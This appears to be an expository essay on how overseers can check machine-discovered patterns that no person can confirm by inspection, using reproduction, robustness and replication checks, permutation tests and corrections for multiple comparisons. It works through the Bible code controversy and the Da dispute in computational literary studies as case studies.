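# Checking machine-discovered patterns when no human can verify them directly

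## What it means to check a pattern nobody can confirm by looking

A machine-discovered pattern is a regularity that a computer reports in books, medical images, genomes or AI systems, and that people did not find and may be unable to confirm by inspection. An overseer, such as a journal editor, a hospital, a regulator or a company about to release a product, still has to decide whether to accept the pattern and act on it. Overseers can't settle their doubts by looking, but they can use other tests. Some are old (statisticians were shuffling data in the 1930s) and some arrived with AI, and they differ considerably in how much evidence a pass provides.

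In a mild example from literary history, *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction* (Underwood, Bamman and Lee, 2018) used a program called BookNLP to analyze 104,000 works of fiction, most of them from between 1780 and 2007. The program identifies the characters, assigns each a gender from names and titles such as "Miss", and collects the verbs, adjectives and possessions associated with them. One finding was that in the middle of the twentieth century fictional women smile and laugh, while men grin and chuckle. Checking this by reading a book a day would take about 285 years, and the reader would have to keep count throughout, because the claim is about rates. For the same reason, a novel full of smiling men would not refute it, and the two lines the paper quotes from Raymond Chandler, whose men do grin a lot, only illustrate it.

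### Three reasons inspection fails

The obstacle with the novels is volume, which is the easiest to work around because an overseer can still open any one book and see whether the program read it correctly. Underwood and colleagues judged the gender of 525 characters by hand, spread across the centuries, to make sure that the program was not less accurate for later books. They also found that women's share of fiction titles fell from about half to about a quarter between 1850 and 1950, and checked this by drawing a fresh sample by hand from the trade magazine *Publishers Weekly*. Only 56% of the sampled works were in their main library collection, but the sample also showed the decline. Hand-checked samples, second collections, shuffled data and reruns with different settings are all suitable when the only obstacle is that there is too much to read.

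Sometimes experts cannot perceive a signal even though it is on the page or screen in front of them. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network that could tell men from women in photographs of the retina, which eye doctors could not do from the same photographs. Checking a sample by eye is therefore useless. But the patient's sex is on record, so an overseer can compare the network's answers with the records for a holdout, a set of photographs the developers kept out of training. Tests against outcomes suit this kind of pattern best, but they become difficult when nobody has recorded the outcome or when it is years away.

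Some machine reasoning is impossible for a person to follow. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle a question about colouring the whole numbers, and the proof filled some 200 terabytes. A certificate or a proof checker can help verify such a result, but more data cannot, because the claim is not statistical. A certificate is extra output that makes an answer far easier to check than it was to find. A proof checker is a small program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Many arguments are hard to translate into a formal language. For those, an overseer can try breaking the argument into pieces small enough to judge, setting AI systems to argue against each other, or looking for contradictions between a system's answers.

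The obstacles can also occur together. When an AI system argues for a conclusion about a drug from ten thousand papers, there is too much material for a person to check, and the argument may well be one nobody can follow. A check that deals with one of these problems doesn't solve the other.

### Reproduction, robustness, replication and validity

People mean different things when they say a finding "holds up." The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) distinguishes three of them. Reproduction means running the same analysis on the same data to see if the result is the same. Robustness is the extent to which the result holds under other, equally justifiable analyses of those data. Replication means testing the same claim on new data. None of the three settles validity, which is whether the measure captures the thing it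 is named after.

The vocabulary is inconsistent, as the Center (a US nonprofit that studies the reliability of research) admits. Its own "reproducibility projects" collected new data. Illmer (2025) explains in *Works on My Machine* that Christof Schöch, who works on computational literary studies at the University of Trier, uses "replication" for the case where everything stays the same.

Schöch's scheme for describing repeat studies is more useful than anyone's labels because it starts from what changed. In *Replication and Computational Literary Studies* (2020), written with van Dalen-Oskam, Antoniak and colleagues, he asks whether a repeat study's research question, method and data match the original's. A team that keeps all three the same is doing a reproduction in the Center's sense. Changing only the method tests robustness, and changing only the data makes the study a replication.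 Schöch treats "same" and "different" as the ends of a scale, since no repeat is identical to the original.

Schöch's own work on the playwright Jean Racine shows why it matters how closely a repeat study matches the original. In 1928 the critic Leo Spitzer argued from close reading that a "dampening effect" runs through Racine's style, and he listed about fifty devices that produce it. Schöch (2024), in *Repetitive Research*, managed to write search queries for 24 of the devices and ran them on digital texts of the same eleven plays. He asked the same question of nearly the same data, but with a very different method. He then added tragedies by Racine's contemporaries and asked whether the dampening belonged to Racine or to the whole period. The question, data and method now all differed from Spitzer's, and Schöch calls the result follow-up research rather than a repeat. Even if the contemporaries'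 plays showed just as much dampening, that would not mean Spitzer had misread Racine, because he never claimed that other authors lacked the effect.

Whether a finding passes one check predicts little about whether it will pass others. The best evidence comes from SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers tested claims from the social and behavioural sciences. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) summarises the results. Teams tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers and matched 54% of them precisely and 74% at least approximately. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts each reanalysed the data in their own way. Only 34% of these reanalyses came close to the original effect, although 74% reached the original conclusion. On new data, 49% of 164 papers replicated, with effects less than half as large as those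 first reported. These measures were only weakly related to one another. SCORE tested ordinary social science, so the percentages may not carry over to machine-discovered patterns. The weak relation between checks probably does, because a bug in the code, a fragile choice of method and an unlucky sample are separate sources of error.

Even reproduction, which sounds trivial, often fails for mundane reasons. Illmer examined 78 papers from a 2024 conference on computational humanities and found that 33 had made their code available. Only seven of those 33 specified the version of every software package they used. Illmer did not try to run any of the code, so the number of reproducible papers may be lower still. In psychology, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* that teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of articles when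 they started from the final dataset, but 28.4% when they started from the raw data. Much of the risk therefore comes from cleaning and sorting the data before the analysis.

A dispute about depression shows that a result can pass several checks and still be in doubt. In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) counted phrases that they take as markers of "cognitive distortions", the inaccurate and overly negative habits of thought that therapists associate with depression. They tracked 241 English phrases, and similar lists in Spanish and German, through more than 14 million books scanned by Google. Use of the phrases surged in all three languages, starting in 1978 in American English, 1984 in Spanish and 2007 in German. Recent levels were well above those of 10,000 sets of randomly chosen phrases.

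Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021), in *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, challenged the finding's robustness on the grounds that Google's collection contained more fiction after 2000. The original team's reply, *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language* (2021), estimated that the growth of fiction would raise the phrases' frequency by only 16% between 1980 and 2019, much less than the rise they had seen. When the team removed fiction altogether, the curve hardly changed. These checks address fiction, but not every other way in which the mix of books may have shifted. Broadstreet's *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams* quotes Schmidt's wider complaint on Twitter that Google "ingesting different books" explains everything.

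Even if the surge passes all of these checks, it could have a cause other than depression. One of the 241 phrases is "I am a", which the team counts as a distortion whether the next words are "loser", "lady" or "honorable person". The team does this because its earlier work found these phrases more often in the language of people with depression. But in a novel, "I am a doctor" describes a character, not the novelist. If first-person narration became more popular, the count would rise in every rerun and in any language where the fashion spread, and it would rise more than the count of random phrases, even if nobody had become more depressed. The team replies that the link between the phrases and depression did not depend on personal pronouns, but that link was found in patients' language and doesn't establish what the phrases mean in a book.

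A pattern can fail to be robust even when it passes the other checks. Underwood and colleagues also trained models to guess a character's gender from about 54 words of description, and took falling accuracy to mean that descriptions depended less on gender. Accuracy fell from the 1840s to 2007 whichever word lists, sources and settings they tried. The trend before 1850, however, depended on debatable decisions, such as whether to exclude "husband" and "girlhood" because they give the gender away. A single graph, drawn from one dataset by one method, can therefore show both a robust trend and a fragile one.

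### How many differences chance produces

Any search through thousands of words will turn up differences, even when none are meaningful. Statisticians can calculate how many to expect by chance, and a toy example is enough to show how.

Suppose an analyst counts how often eight novels, four from the 1920s and four from the 1950s, use the word "grin" per 100,000 words, and finds that every 1950s novel uses it more than any 1920s novel. A permutation test measures how surprising that would be if the decade made no difference. The analyst assigns the decade labels to the novels in all 70 possible ways, four novels to each decade, and counts the assignments in which the gap between the group averages is at least as large as the real one. Only the real assignment and the one with the decades swapped meet that condition, so the probability is 2 in 70, or about 0.029.

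That figure is the p-value: the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. It is not the probability that the finding is a fluke, though people often read it so. Nor does a small p-value explain anything. If the four 1950s novels all happen to be detective stories, the gap may have more to do with detectives than with the decade. (For larger collections the number of deals becomes astronomical, and a computer tries a few thousand at random.)

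By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. That standard is tolerable for one word chosen in advance. But if an analyst compares 10,000 words between two large groups of novels that don't really differ in their use of any of them, about 5% of the words, or 500, will pass by chance. If the analyst reports only those 500, readers will see a long list of significant contrasts and easily come up with a story to explain it. Psychologists call this tendency to see meaningful connections where none exist apophenia.

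The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each word must reach 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005. The chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, and 10,000 × 0.000005 is 0.05 again. This holds even for words that rise and fall together, as "grin" and "grinned" do. But the correction also throws out real differences. With eight novels, no word could pass, because the smallest p-value the test can produce is 2 in 70. With equal groups, a word can pass only if there are at least eleven novels on each side, which gives 705,432 possible deals. With exactly eleven, the word must also separate the groups perfectly.

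The correction also covers only the comparisons the analyst counts. An analyst who tries three ways of dating the novels, or drops an awkward one after seeing the results, has made more than 10,000 comparisons, but the exact number is unknown. Statisticians call these unrecorded alternatives forking paths. *Replicability* (2025) names selective reporting as the dominant cause of failed replications in many fields, and one form of it is to search without a prior question, pick the most salient pattern and only then form a hypothesis to test.

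### Trusting a finding without understanding it

A pattern might pass all these tests and still make no sense to the people who have to act on it. Philosophers disagree about how much that matters.

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys called the underlying condition epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to someone who does not know all the steps that bear on whether its result deserves belief. It is essentially opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. No human can follow the billions of operations in a large simulation, so by this definition large simulations are essentially opaque to all of us.

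Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, accept the opacity but argue that belief can still be justified. They draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands how the process works. People trusted their eyes, for example, long before anyone understood optics. For simulations, they name four sources of evidence that the process is reliable: verification and validation (roughly, whether the program computes what it should and whether its output matches the world), robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts.

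A weather model does well on that list because anyone can compare years of its forecasts with the actual weather. A new method that has just produced its first finding about 104,000 novels has almost no track record, and expert knowledge counts for less when the experts cannot perceive the signal. So even someone who accepts reliabilism may have little reason to trust a machine-discovered pattern, at least early on.

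A long record of success would not satisfy other critics. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools encourage illusions of understanding, in which scientists believe they understand more of the world than they do. They also warned that a field may drift towards the questions its tools handle well, and produce more while understanding less. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of science, since reliability can satisfy people who want dependable answers but not those who want explanations.

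The objection also has a practical side, which seems to me harder for a reliabilist to dismiss. Understanding a pattern helps people foresee when it will stop holding. If a hospital's image classifier works by detecting the make of the camera, its record may be excellent until the hospital buys new cameras.

Underwood and colleagues write that they cannot fully explain why "grin" and "chuckle" became men's words. They noticed that "smile" and "laugh" had become women's words first, almost as though smiling had become inappropriate for men once women did so much of it. That explanation is a guess, and the count could be sound even if the guess is wrong.

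## How analysis choices created a pattern: the Bible code

The permutation test on eight novels assumed that the analyst would have compared the same word in the same way whatever the novels contained. Analysts often settle such details after looking at their data, which can make a p-value far too small even when they run only one test and act in good faith. The Bible code is an unusually well-documented case. In the 1990s three researchers claimed that the Hebrew text of Genesis contains hidden names of rabbis close to the dates of their births and deaths, although the rabbis lived thousands of years after the text was written.

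### One test, many possible tests

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, imagine a researcher who expects Democrats to do better on a maths test about health care and Republicans to do better on one about the military. The theory could explain the pattern if it appeared only among men, who may be more ideological, or only among women, who may be more sensitive to context. The researcher must also decide who counts as a Democrat on a seven-point scale and how to treat independents. Each decision may be sensible, and the researcher may well calculate only one p-value.

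But a p-value also depends on data the researcher never saw, namely what the study would produce if it were repeated and there were no effect. Different data might have led the researcher to a different test. Suppose the researcher would have reported a difference among men or among women, whichever stood out. Each group has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The chance is the same if the researcher spots the promising group on a graph and tests only that one. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, therefore argues that one needs to know which analyses the researcher would have run on other data, as well as which they ran.

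Gelman and Loken distinguish this from cheating. An analyst who fixes the analysis choices φ before seeing the data y calculates the test statistic T(y; φ), and the p-value has its usual meaning. An analyst who fishes for a result calculates T for many values of φ and reports the best one. On a forking path, the analyst calculates T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details depend on the data, and usually believes that those details were fixed in advance.

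One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2013 study in which Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. When criticized, Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test exactly that hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that a result for red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory. Beall and Tracy could also have chosen different days to compare. They compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all the others, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25.

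Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with a researcher who answers that different data would of course have led to a different paper, since papers should report what people find. But they object that the researcher then has to give up the p-value, because nobody can say how often chance would produce such a result.

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) tested how much a few analysis choices can raise the false-positive rate. It simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect for each of several scenarios, and counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level. An analyst who could choose between two related outcome measures, or average them, got a false positive 9.5% of the time. Testing after 20 people per group, and adding ten more per group if the result was not yet significant, gave a rate of 7.7%. The rate was 11.7% when the analyst could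 take gender into account, and 12.6% when the analyst could drop one of three experimental conditions. An analyst with all four options got a false positive 60.7% of the time.

Simmons and colleagues also ran an experiment with 20 students and used such freedoms to reach an absurd conclusion from genuine data. Students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than students who had heard a different song (p = 0.040). The team had adjusted for the age of the students' fathers, which sounds like good practice.

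Critics of a finished study usually can't prove that its authors would have analysed other data differently. Gelman and Loken infer this from the looseness of the theory and from what similar studies did. In the Bible code dispute, the critics could get more evidence because they could test the alternatives on a computer.

### Rabbis and dates in Genesis

An equidistant letter sequence is a word spelled by letters at equal intervals in a text, ignoring spaces. Its letters occupy positions n, n+d, n+2d, and so on up to n+(k−1)d, where n is the start, d the skip and k the number of letters. For example, "Underwood" contains "new" with n = 2, d = 2 and k = 3. The skip can be thousands of letters, or negative, in which case the word runs backwards.

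Such words are common. *The Torah Codes* (1998), by Bar-Hillel, Bar-Natan and McKay, reports that the four Hebrew letters of "Torah" occur 56,769 times in this form among the 78,064 letters of Genesis. Related words also turn up near each other in ordinary books. The journalist Michael Drosnin, whose bestseller *The Bible Code* made the subject famous, challenged his critics to find a prime minister's assassination encoded in *Moby Dick*. McKay soon found patterns there that appeared to describe several famous assassinations, as well as the assassination of Drosnin himself.

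The serious claim for the Bible code was statistical. In *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis*, Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg (1994) tested whether related words lie closer together in Genesis than chance would allow. They took famous rabbis from a Hebrew encyclopedia and paired their names with the day and month of their death or, where available, birth. Hebrew dates are written in letters, so they can be hidden words too. The first list had 34 rabbis with entries of at least three columns. To avoid appearing to fit the test to the data, they then made a second list of 32 rabbis with entries of between 1.5 and 3 columns, and said they had changed nothing else. The published result comes from the second list.

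To measure closeness, they imagined the text written in rows and wound round a cylinder, so that letters far apart in the text could become neighbours. They combined the distances between a name and a date over several row lengths, and compared the result with up to 124 deformed versions, in which the last three letters of each hidden word could be slightly out of place. A name and date scored 1/125 if no deformed version was as close as the true one, and 1 if all of them were. They summarised the scores for the whole list with four statistics. One counted the low scores, another multiplied all the scores together, and the other two did the same without names of the form "Rabbi X".

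The significance test was a permutation test, in which a computer randomly reassigned the dates among the rabbis 999,999 times. On the best of the four statistics, the true pairing ranked fourth out of a million. Witztum and colleagues multiplied 0.000004 by four, the Bonferroni correction for having four statistics, and got 0.000016, or roughly 1 in 60,000. For the same list, the true pairing never ranked better than about 212,000th in the opening of a Hebrew *War and Peace*, in Isaiah or in scrambled versions of Genesis.

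The referees of *Statistical Science* were baffled, and the editor, Robert Kass, published the paper as a "challenging puzzle". The paper had more safeguards than many published findings, including a fresh sample, control texts and a correction for multiple tests.

### Looking for room to choose

Five years later the same journal published a reply, *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues, 1999), which found flaws in the permutation test itself. Some rabbis have many names and dates and others have few, so different pairings produce different numbers of word pairs. The true pairing produced more word pairs than about 98% of the shuffled pairings, for reasons unrelated to the text of Genesis. The statistician Persi Diaconis had proposed a test without this flaw, and it gave results hundreds of times weaker. But McKay and colleagues couldn't show that the flaw explained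 the whole result. They were willing to grant that something other than chance was at work, and looked for it in the data.

The result depended on very few rabbis. Without the four who contributed most, the significance fell from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30. A single name out of 102 accounted for a factor of ten, and the five most influential names for a factor of 860. A few decisions about names could therefore determine whether the experiment succeeded. This doesn't show that anyone chose the names badly, because removing the most helpful items will weaken any result.

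There were many such decisions, because a famous rabbi may have nicknames, acronyms, book titles that serve as names, and several spellings of each. The 1994 list used fewer than half of the available forms. The 1994 paper attributes the selection to Shlomo Havlin, a bibliographer at Bar-Ilan University who worked from a database of rabbinical writings. Havlin later wrote that he had relied on scholarly intuition, had made several mistakes and might now decide some cases differently. The second list had to use the same kinds of name as the first, but this rule still left room for judgement about every rabbi.

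To find out whether the choice of names and spellings left enough room to create the pattern, Bar-Natan and McKay tried to create it in a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*. They kept 83 of the names on the second list, deleted 20 and added 29, often exchanging one valid spelling for another. Their list produced a result with a significance of one in a million in the first 78,064 letters of the translation, but nothing of interest in Genesis. Menachem Cohen, a Bible scholar at Bar-Ilan, saw "no essential difference" in quality between the two lists, and one rabbi who inspected them called them "equally appalling".

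By deliberately tuning their list of names for *War and Peace*, Bar-Natan and McKay showed that the choice of names was enough to produce the result. This doesn't prove that anyone tuned the Genesis list, and Witztum and Rips have always denied doing so.

The dates involved fewer choices, so they are easier to examine. Witztum and colleagues wrote each date in three ways and left out at least five others. McKay and colleagues tested each form separately. Each figure below is the share of pairings that scored at least as well as the true pairing on the best of the four statistics, so a smaller figure means a stronger result.

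| Date form, word for word | Used in 1994? | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 May" | yes | 0.165751 | 0.000017 |
| "in 1 May" | yes | 0.000008 | 0.008844 |
| "1 in May" | yes | 0.006070 | 0.008804 |
| "in 1 in May" | no | 0.068478 | 0.429256 |
| "1 of May" ("of" as a prefix) | no | 0.581777 | 0.274167 |
| As printed in the encyclopedia | partly | 0.070780 | 0.277658 |

Each of the three chosen forms did well on at least one list, and the forms left out did badly on both. McKay and colleagues tried all 255 possible combinations of the eight forms on four measures of success, two for each list. The combination used in 1994 ranked first on two measures, third on another and sixth on the last. They drew no exact conclusion, because some forms are more common in Hebrew and a researcher might reasonably prefer those.

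### The study of variations

Witztum and colleagues wrote in 1994 that other ways of defining distance were unlikely to change the results much. McKay and colleagues tested this in what they called a study of variations. They changed one detail of the experiment at a time and recorded whether the result became stronger or weaker.

Some choices in an experiment have nothing to do with whether a code exists, such as whether to round a half up or down. If the experimenters made these choices without knowing how they would affect the result, some will have helped and others hurt. Suppose an experiment has 20 such choices, each with two options. If two designs differ in only one choice, then, leaving ties aside, one gives a better result than the other. Changing the better design into the worse one does harm, and the reverse change helps. So, over all possible designs, exactly half of the single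 changes do harm, and a typical design should have about ten harmful changes out of 20. Under a further assumption, roughly that two changes which each weaken the result also weaken it together, the number of harmful changes has the same distribution as the number of heads in 20 coin tosses. Eighteen or more harmful changes would then occur in about two of every 10,000 designs.

Lucky results also tend to get weaker when someone varies the experiment, just as the top scorers on one exam tend to do worse on the next. McKay and colleagues accepted this. If there is no code and the original result was an extraordinary fluke, most changes should weaken it. If the code is real, there is no particular reason to expect this. A long run of changes that weaken the result therefore counts against the code, but it can't by itself distinguish deliberate or accidental tuning from luck, and the argument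 against luck is the original p-value.

McKay and colleagues tried 67 alternatives to the method's central distance formula, all measuring the same sort of compactness. None of them improved the permutation test result for either list. One of the cruder scores that Witztum and colleagues had used before they adopted the permutation test improved for the second list in 19 cases, but the permutation result got worse in all 19.

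The tables of changes to the method contain 135 variations in total. The permutation result for the second list, published in 1994, became weaker in 118 of them, stayed within 5% of its original value in 13 and became stronger in four.

One of these settings limited how many hidden copies of a word the program would consider. The 1994 team set the limit to give an expected ten copies, and said that its only purpose was to save computing time. If so, the exact number shouldn't matter. But the second list's result weakened by a factor of 19.5 with a limit of five, 2 with a limit of 15, and 79 with a limit of 50. Changing the choices about dates also tended to weaken the result, with exceptions. Writing one month's name in full instead of in its common short form weakened the second list's result by a factor of 51, although it affected only a few rabbis. But adding an available birth date for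 Rabbi Emdin would have made the result about three times stronger.

McKay and colleagues still refused to calculate how improbable all this was. Real choices often have more than two options, and some options exclude each other. Many of the variations overlap, and a defender could argue that certain choices weren't arbitrary. They also couldn't measure how closely the coin-tossing assumption held. They published the scores and left readers to judge, which seems right because a tiny probability would have depended on their own choice of variations and so had the same forking-paths problem.

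McKay and colleagues also noticed that one of the scores reported in 1987 was almost identical for the two lists, 1.29 × 10⁻⁹ for the first and 1.15 × 10⁻⁹ for the second. When they split the 66 rabbis into two groups at random, the scores came that close less than once in a hundred tries, and typically differed by a factor of about 700. A real code would give no reason to expect such a close match, but someone who adjusted the second list until it did as well as the first might well produce one. They gave this result little weight, however, because they had noticed the match before they thought of testing it.

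The study of variations also can't show which choice somebody tuned. If an experimenter selects names that happen to do well with one distance formula, those names will probably do less well with any other, so the formula will look tuned even if nobody tried an alternative. Bar-Hillel and colleagues make this point with their own *War and Peace* list. They had adjusted only the names, but the same checks would have made the dates and the distance formula look tuned as well.

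### Fresh lists and old manuscripts

If the choice of names had produced the result, a list compiled by a disinterested expert should not reproduce it. McKay and colleagues asked Simcha Emanuel, a specialist in rabbinical history at Tel Aviv University, to compile names for the same 32 rabbis without looking at the earlier lists. The best of the four statistics was 0.233, meaning that almost a quarter of the shuffled pairings did as well as the correct one. For 26 rabbis with shorter encyclopedia entries, the best was 0.404.

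They then re-enacted the 1994 experiment more closely. Emanuel studied the names on the first list and tried to match its style in a corrected version of the second, which gave a significance level of 0.254. After McKay and colleagues pointed out some differences in style, he revised his list, and the overall significance level came to 0.066. They reported this result too, and admitted that their intervention made the revised list less independent. Of the three lists, this one came nearest to a positive result, but 0.066 is still thousands of times weaker than 1 in 60,000.

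A code in the original text of Genesis would also have had to survive many centuries of changes to the letters. Adding or losing one letter within the span of a hidden word destroys that word. Deleting ten letters at random places in Genesis weakened the second list's result by a factor of 4,000 on average, and deleting 50 eliminated it. The 1994 experiment used an edition from 1962. The oldest complete Hebrew Bible, the Leningrad Codex, differs from that edition by 22 letters in Genesis, and the fragments from the Dead Sea Scrolls differ from it by between one letter in 1,200 and one in 20.

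### Witztum's replies

Witztum answered nearly every part of the critique, and the argument went on for years. His main objection to the *War and Peace* list was that it broke rules Havlin had followed for Genesis. McKay replied in *Codes in War and Peace* (2001) that Havlin had written down these rules nine or ten years after the data first appeared, to defend the data, and that the original list often broke the rules.

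Their quarrel over Rabbi Moshe Zacut is typical. The 1994 list gives his surname as "Zacut", "Zacuto" and "Zacuta", and Witztum considered it a mistake to use only the first. McKay answered that the rabbi himself preferred "Zacut", and that the 1994 list leaves out dozens of equally common variants for other rabbis. He conceded that some of these omissions hurt the original result and others made no difference, but claimed that the inconsistencies favoured success on the whole.

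Witztum also maintained that McKay and colleagues had run the Emanuel experiment improperly and that its data supported the code. He called the study of variations either invalid or proof of something else. The critics rejected both objections in answers listed on their web page, *Statistical Science publishes Bible Codes Refutation*, but in their 2002 answer on the variations they questioned one of their own earlier conclusions. The study of variations is therefore better read as showing a strong tendency than as an exact measurement.

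### The committee in Jerusalem

In 1996, while the dispute was still growing, a committee formed at the Hebrew University that was supposed to settle a related claim by Harold Gans. Gans had replaced the rabbis' dates with the cities where they were born or died, and he too had reported a very strong result. The committee included Rips for the supporters and Bar-Natan for the sceptics. The game theorist Robert Aumann, who for years had thought the case for the codes ironclad, chaired it.

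The committee members designed two experiments, one new and one that followed Gans's procedure closely. *The Gans Report* (Bar-Natan, 2002) explains that the mathematician Hillel Furstenberg chose outside experts to compile the place names, and that nobody told the experts how the committee would analyse them. Out of a million, the true pairings ranked 463,406th in one experiment and 578,075th in the other, about where they would fall by chance. McKay did the calculation and Witztum confirmed it.

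This didn't end the argument. In *Findings of the Committee to Investigate the Gans-Inbal Results*, Aumann and Furstenberg (2004) reported two failures to confirm the code, but a third committee member, Isaak Lapides, refused to sign. He and Witztum had found dozens of errors in the data. One expert had supplied places for the wrong rabbi, and another had received his instructions orally and listed a region, Moravia, among the communities. Witztum argued that only accurate data could be expected to reveal a code. He had a point, since errors dilute real patterns, but the successful 1994 lists also contained errors, including at least seven in the selection of rabbis and at least two dates that were probably wrong.

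Aumann, Furstenberg and colleagues published four separate verdicts in *Analyses of the “Gans” Committee Report* (2004), two for the report and two against. Furstenberg thought that no test could ever refute the underlying claim outright, because nobody knows which events a divine author would encode or how that author would spell them. Aumann had come to believe that the data involved too many judgement calls to support any meaningful scientific conclusion, and he returned to his original view that the codes were improbable. The 1999 critique had convinced him that someone could have manipulated the data, though not that anyone had. He knew the people on both sides and found the accusations hard to believe, but he found the codes even harder to believe.

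Nobody has established who made which choice. In a lecture around 1985, Rips said "we took every possible variation we could think of", without mentioning Havlin. Witztum later said that Havlin had prepared only the names, while Havlin wrote in 1997 that he had checked the dates too. McKay and colleagues called what had happened "tuning" and declined to speculate about how it came about. They could still find the fault because Witztum and colleagues had published their lists of names and dates and distributed a program. The program had half a dozen errors and didn't reproduce every published figure, but it was enough to rerun the experiment with other choices.

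## What rerunning the analyses settled in computational literary studies

A dispute that began among literary scholars in 2019 centered on rerunning analyses, as the Bible code dispute had, but this time the two sides rarely agreed on what a rerun had tested. It began with *The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies* (Da 2019), which attacked research that draws literary conclusions from word counts. Nan Z. Da, who taught literature at Notre Dame, reran several published analyses with a statistician's help. The scholars she criticized and others replied in Critical Inquiry's online forum *Computational Literary Studies* (2019).

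Da argues that computational findings that survive reasonable changes to the analysis tell readers what they already knew, and that "what is not obvious is not robust". She thinks the problem is built into the field. Companies that mine text have good economic reasons to discard nuance, because they have enormous amounts of text and need quick decisions. Literary scholars have far fewer texts and study the nuance itself. Da also gives a study no credit for agreeing with established scholarship, since she considers such results tautological or superficial.

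That last point is too strict. People normally test a new instrument on things they already know, and if a method recovers familiar facts, they have some reason to trust it on unfamiliar ones. Some findings also don't fit the dilemma. The long decline in women's share of fiction titles, for example, is hardly obvious, but it appeared again in a separate sample. Da's claim that surprising results fail when checked is empirical, though, and three of her reruns show how hard it is to test.

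### Topics that change when documents go missing

A topic model starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each document, and ignores word order. It treats a topic as a list of word probabilities, and a document as a mixture of topics. One topic might give high probabilities to "ship", "captain" and "deck", and that topic might make up 60% of a chapter of *Moby Dick*. The researcher chooses the number of topics. The program typically begins with a random guess and adjusts the topics and mixtures until they fit the word counts well. Then the researcher reads the most probable words in each topic and names it.

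In 2014 Andrew Goldstone and Ted Underwood used a topic model to trace how the vocabulary of literary scholarship changed over more than a century of journal articles. Da fitted her own model, removed 1% of the documents, and found that the topics changed.

In *A computational critique of a computational critique of computational critique* (2019), Ben Schmidt denied that this was a replication. He pointed out that Da used different software with a different fitting method, gave it word frequencies instead of counts, and apparently did not tune the settings as Goldstone had. Any of these could change the topics. Schmidt also accused her of giving extra weight to rare words, but withdrew the charge when Goldstone noticed that a setting in her code switched the weighting off.

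Da's test also needed a control in which the model was fitted twice to the complete collection, from different random starting points. If those two fits differed just as much, the missing documents would not explain the change. Underwood replied that variation between runs is a basic premise of topic modeling, and that every author Da cited had acknowledged it. Goldstone and Underwood, in *What Can Topic Models of PMLA Teach Us*, had earlier compared separate models of a single journal and found that they overlapped in places and diverged in others. They likened two such models to jigsaw puzzles of the same picture, one cut into 100 pieces and the other into 150, with no pieces in common.

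A topic model's topics can change between runs while the overall pattern stays the same, but a claim that this has happened needs evidence. If a historian claims that a certain vocabulary spread after 1970, the useful test is to fit the model many times, match the topics across runs and see whether the rise persists. Da showed that the topics changed, but did not test whether the historical trend persisted.

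Other research gives better grounds for her suspicion. Luís Amaral's group at Northwestern University ran the standard algorithm on artificial documents in several languages that shared no words. Sorting these documents should have been trivial, but Research & Development World reports that the algorithm's results differed each time and were often inaccurate.

More computing power would not remove all the ambiguity. Ke, Montiel Olea and Nesbit (2024), in *Robust machine learning algorithms for text analysis*, show that the texts do not determine the parameters of the standard topic model. Suppose, for example, that two documents contain only the words "ship" and "love", in proportions of 60/40 and 40/60. One model has a 60/40 topic and a 40/60 topic, and each document consists entirely of one of them. Another has a pure "ship" topic and a pure "love" topic, which the documents mix 60/40 and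 40/60. Both models reproduce the word frequencies exactly, but the documents have no topic in common in the first, while their mixtures overlap by 80% in the second. The choice between them depends on the prior, the assumptions about likely topics that the analyst builds in beforehand. Ke and colleagues offer two algorithms that report the range of answers different priors would give.

A result that stays stable across reruns can still be an artefact. In *Do topic models warp time?*, Underwood describes one in studies that use topic models to measure the pace of cultural change, where change tends to look fastest near the middle of whatever period the researcher has chosen. Rerunning the analysis on the same period could reproduce that peak.

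### A different list of common words

Hoyt Long and Richard Jean So built a model to recognise stream of consciousness, the style writers such as Joyce and Woolf use to convey a character's passing thoughts. They gave it 13 linguistic features, ten of which together reliably separated stream-of-consciousness passages from realist fiction. The most distinctive was the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8.

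Researchers often remove stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of", before counting. Without "the", the ratio in the example rises to 1. Long and So had compiled a stopword list for fiction of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Da used what she called a standard list instead, and the link between the ratio and stream of consciousness disappeared.

Long and So replied in the Critical Inquiry forum that the ratio with stopwords and the ratio without them are separate features. Their model contained both, and they had already found the second to be of little use. They also said that Da had altered one feature and declared the whole model faulty, when she should have rerun the model to see whether its accuracy fell. Da answered that, by their own account, the model relied mostly on that feature, and that she needed more time to rerun the alternatives responsibly.

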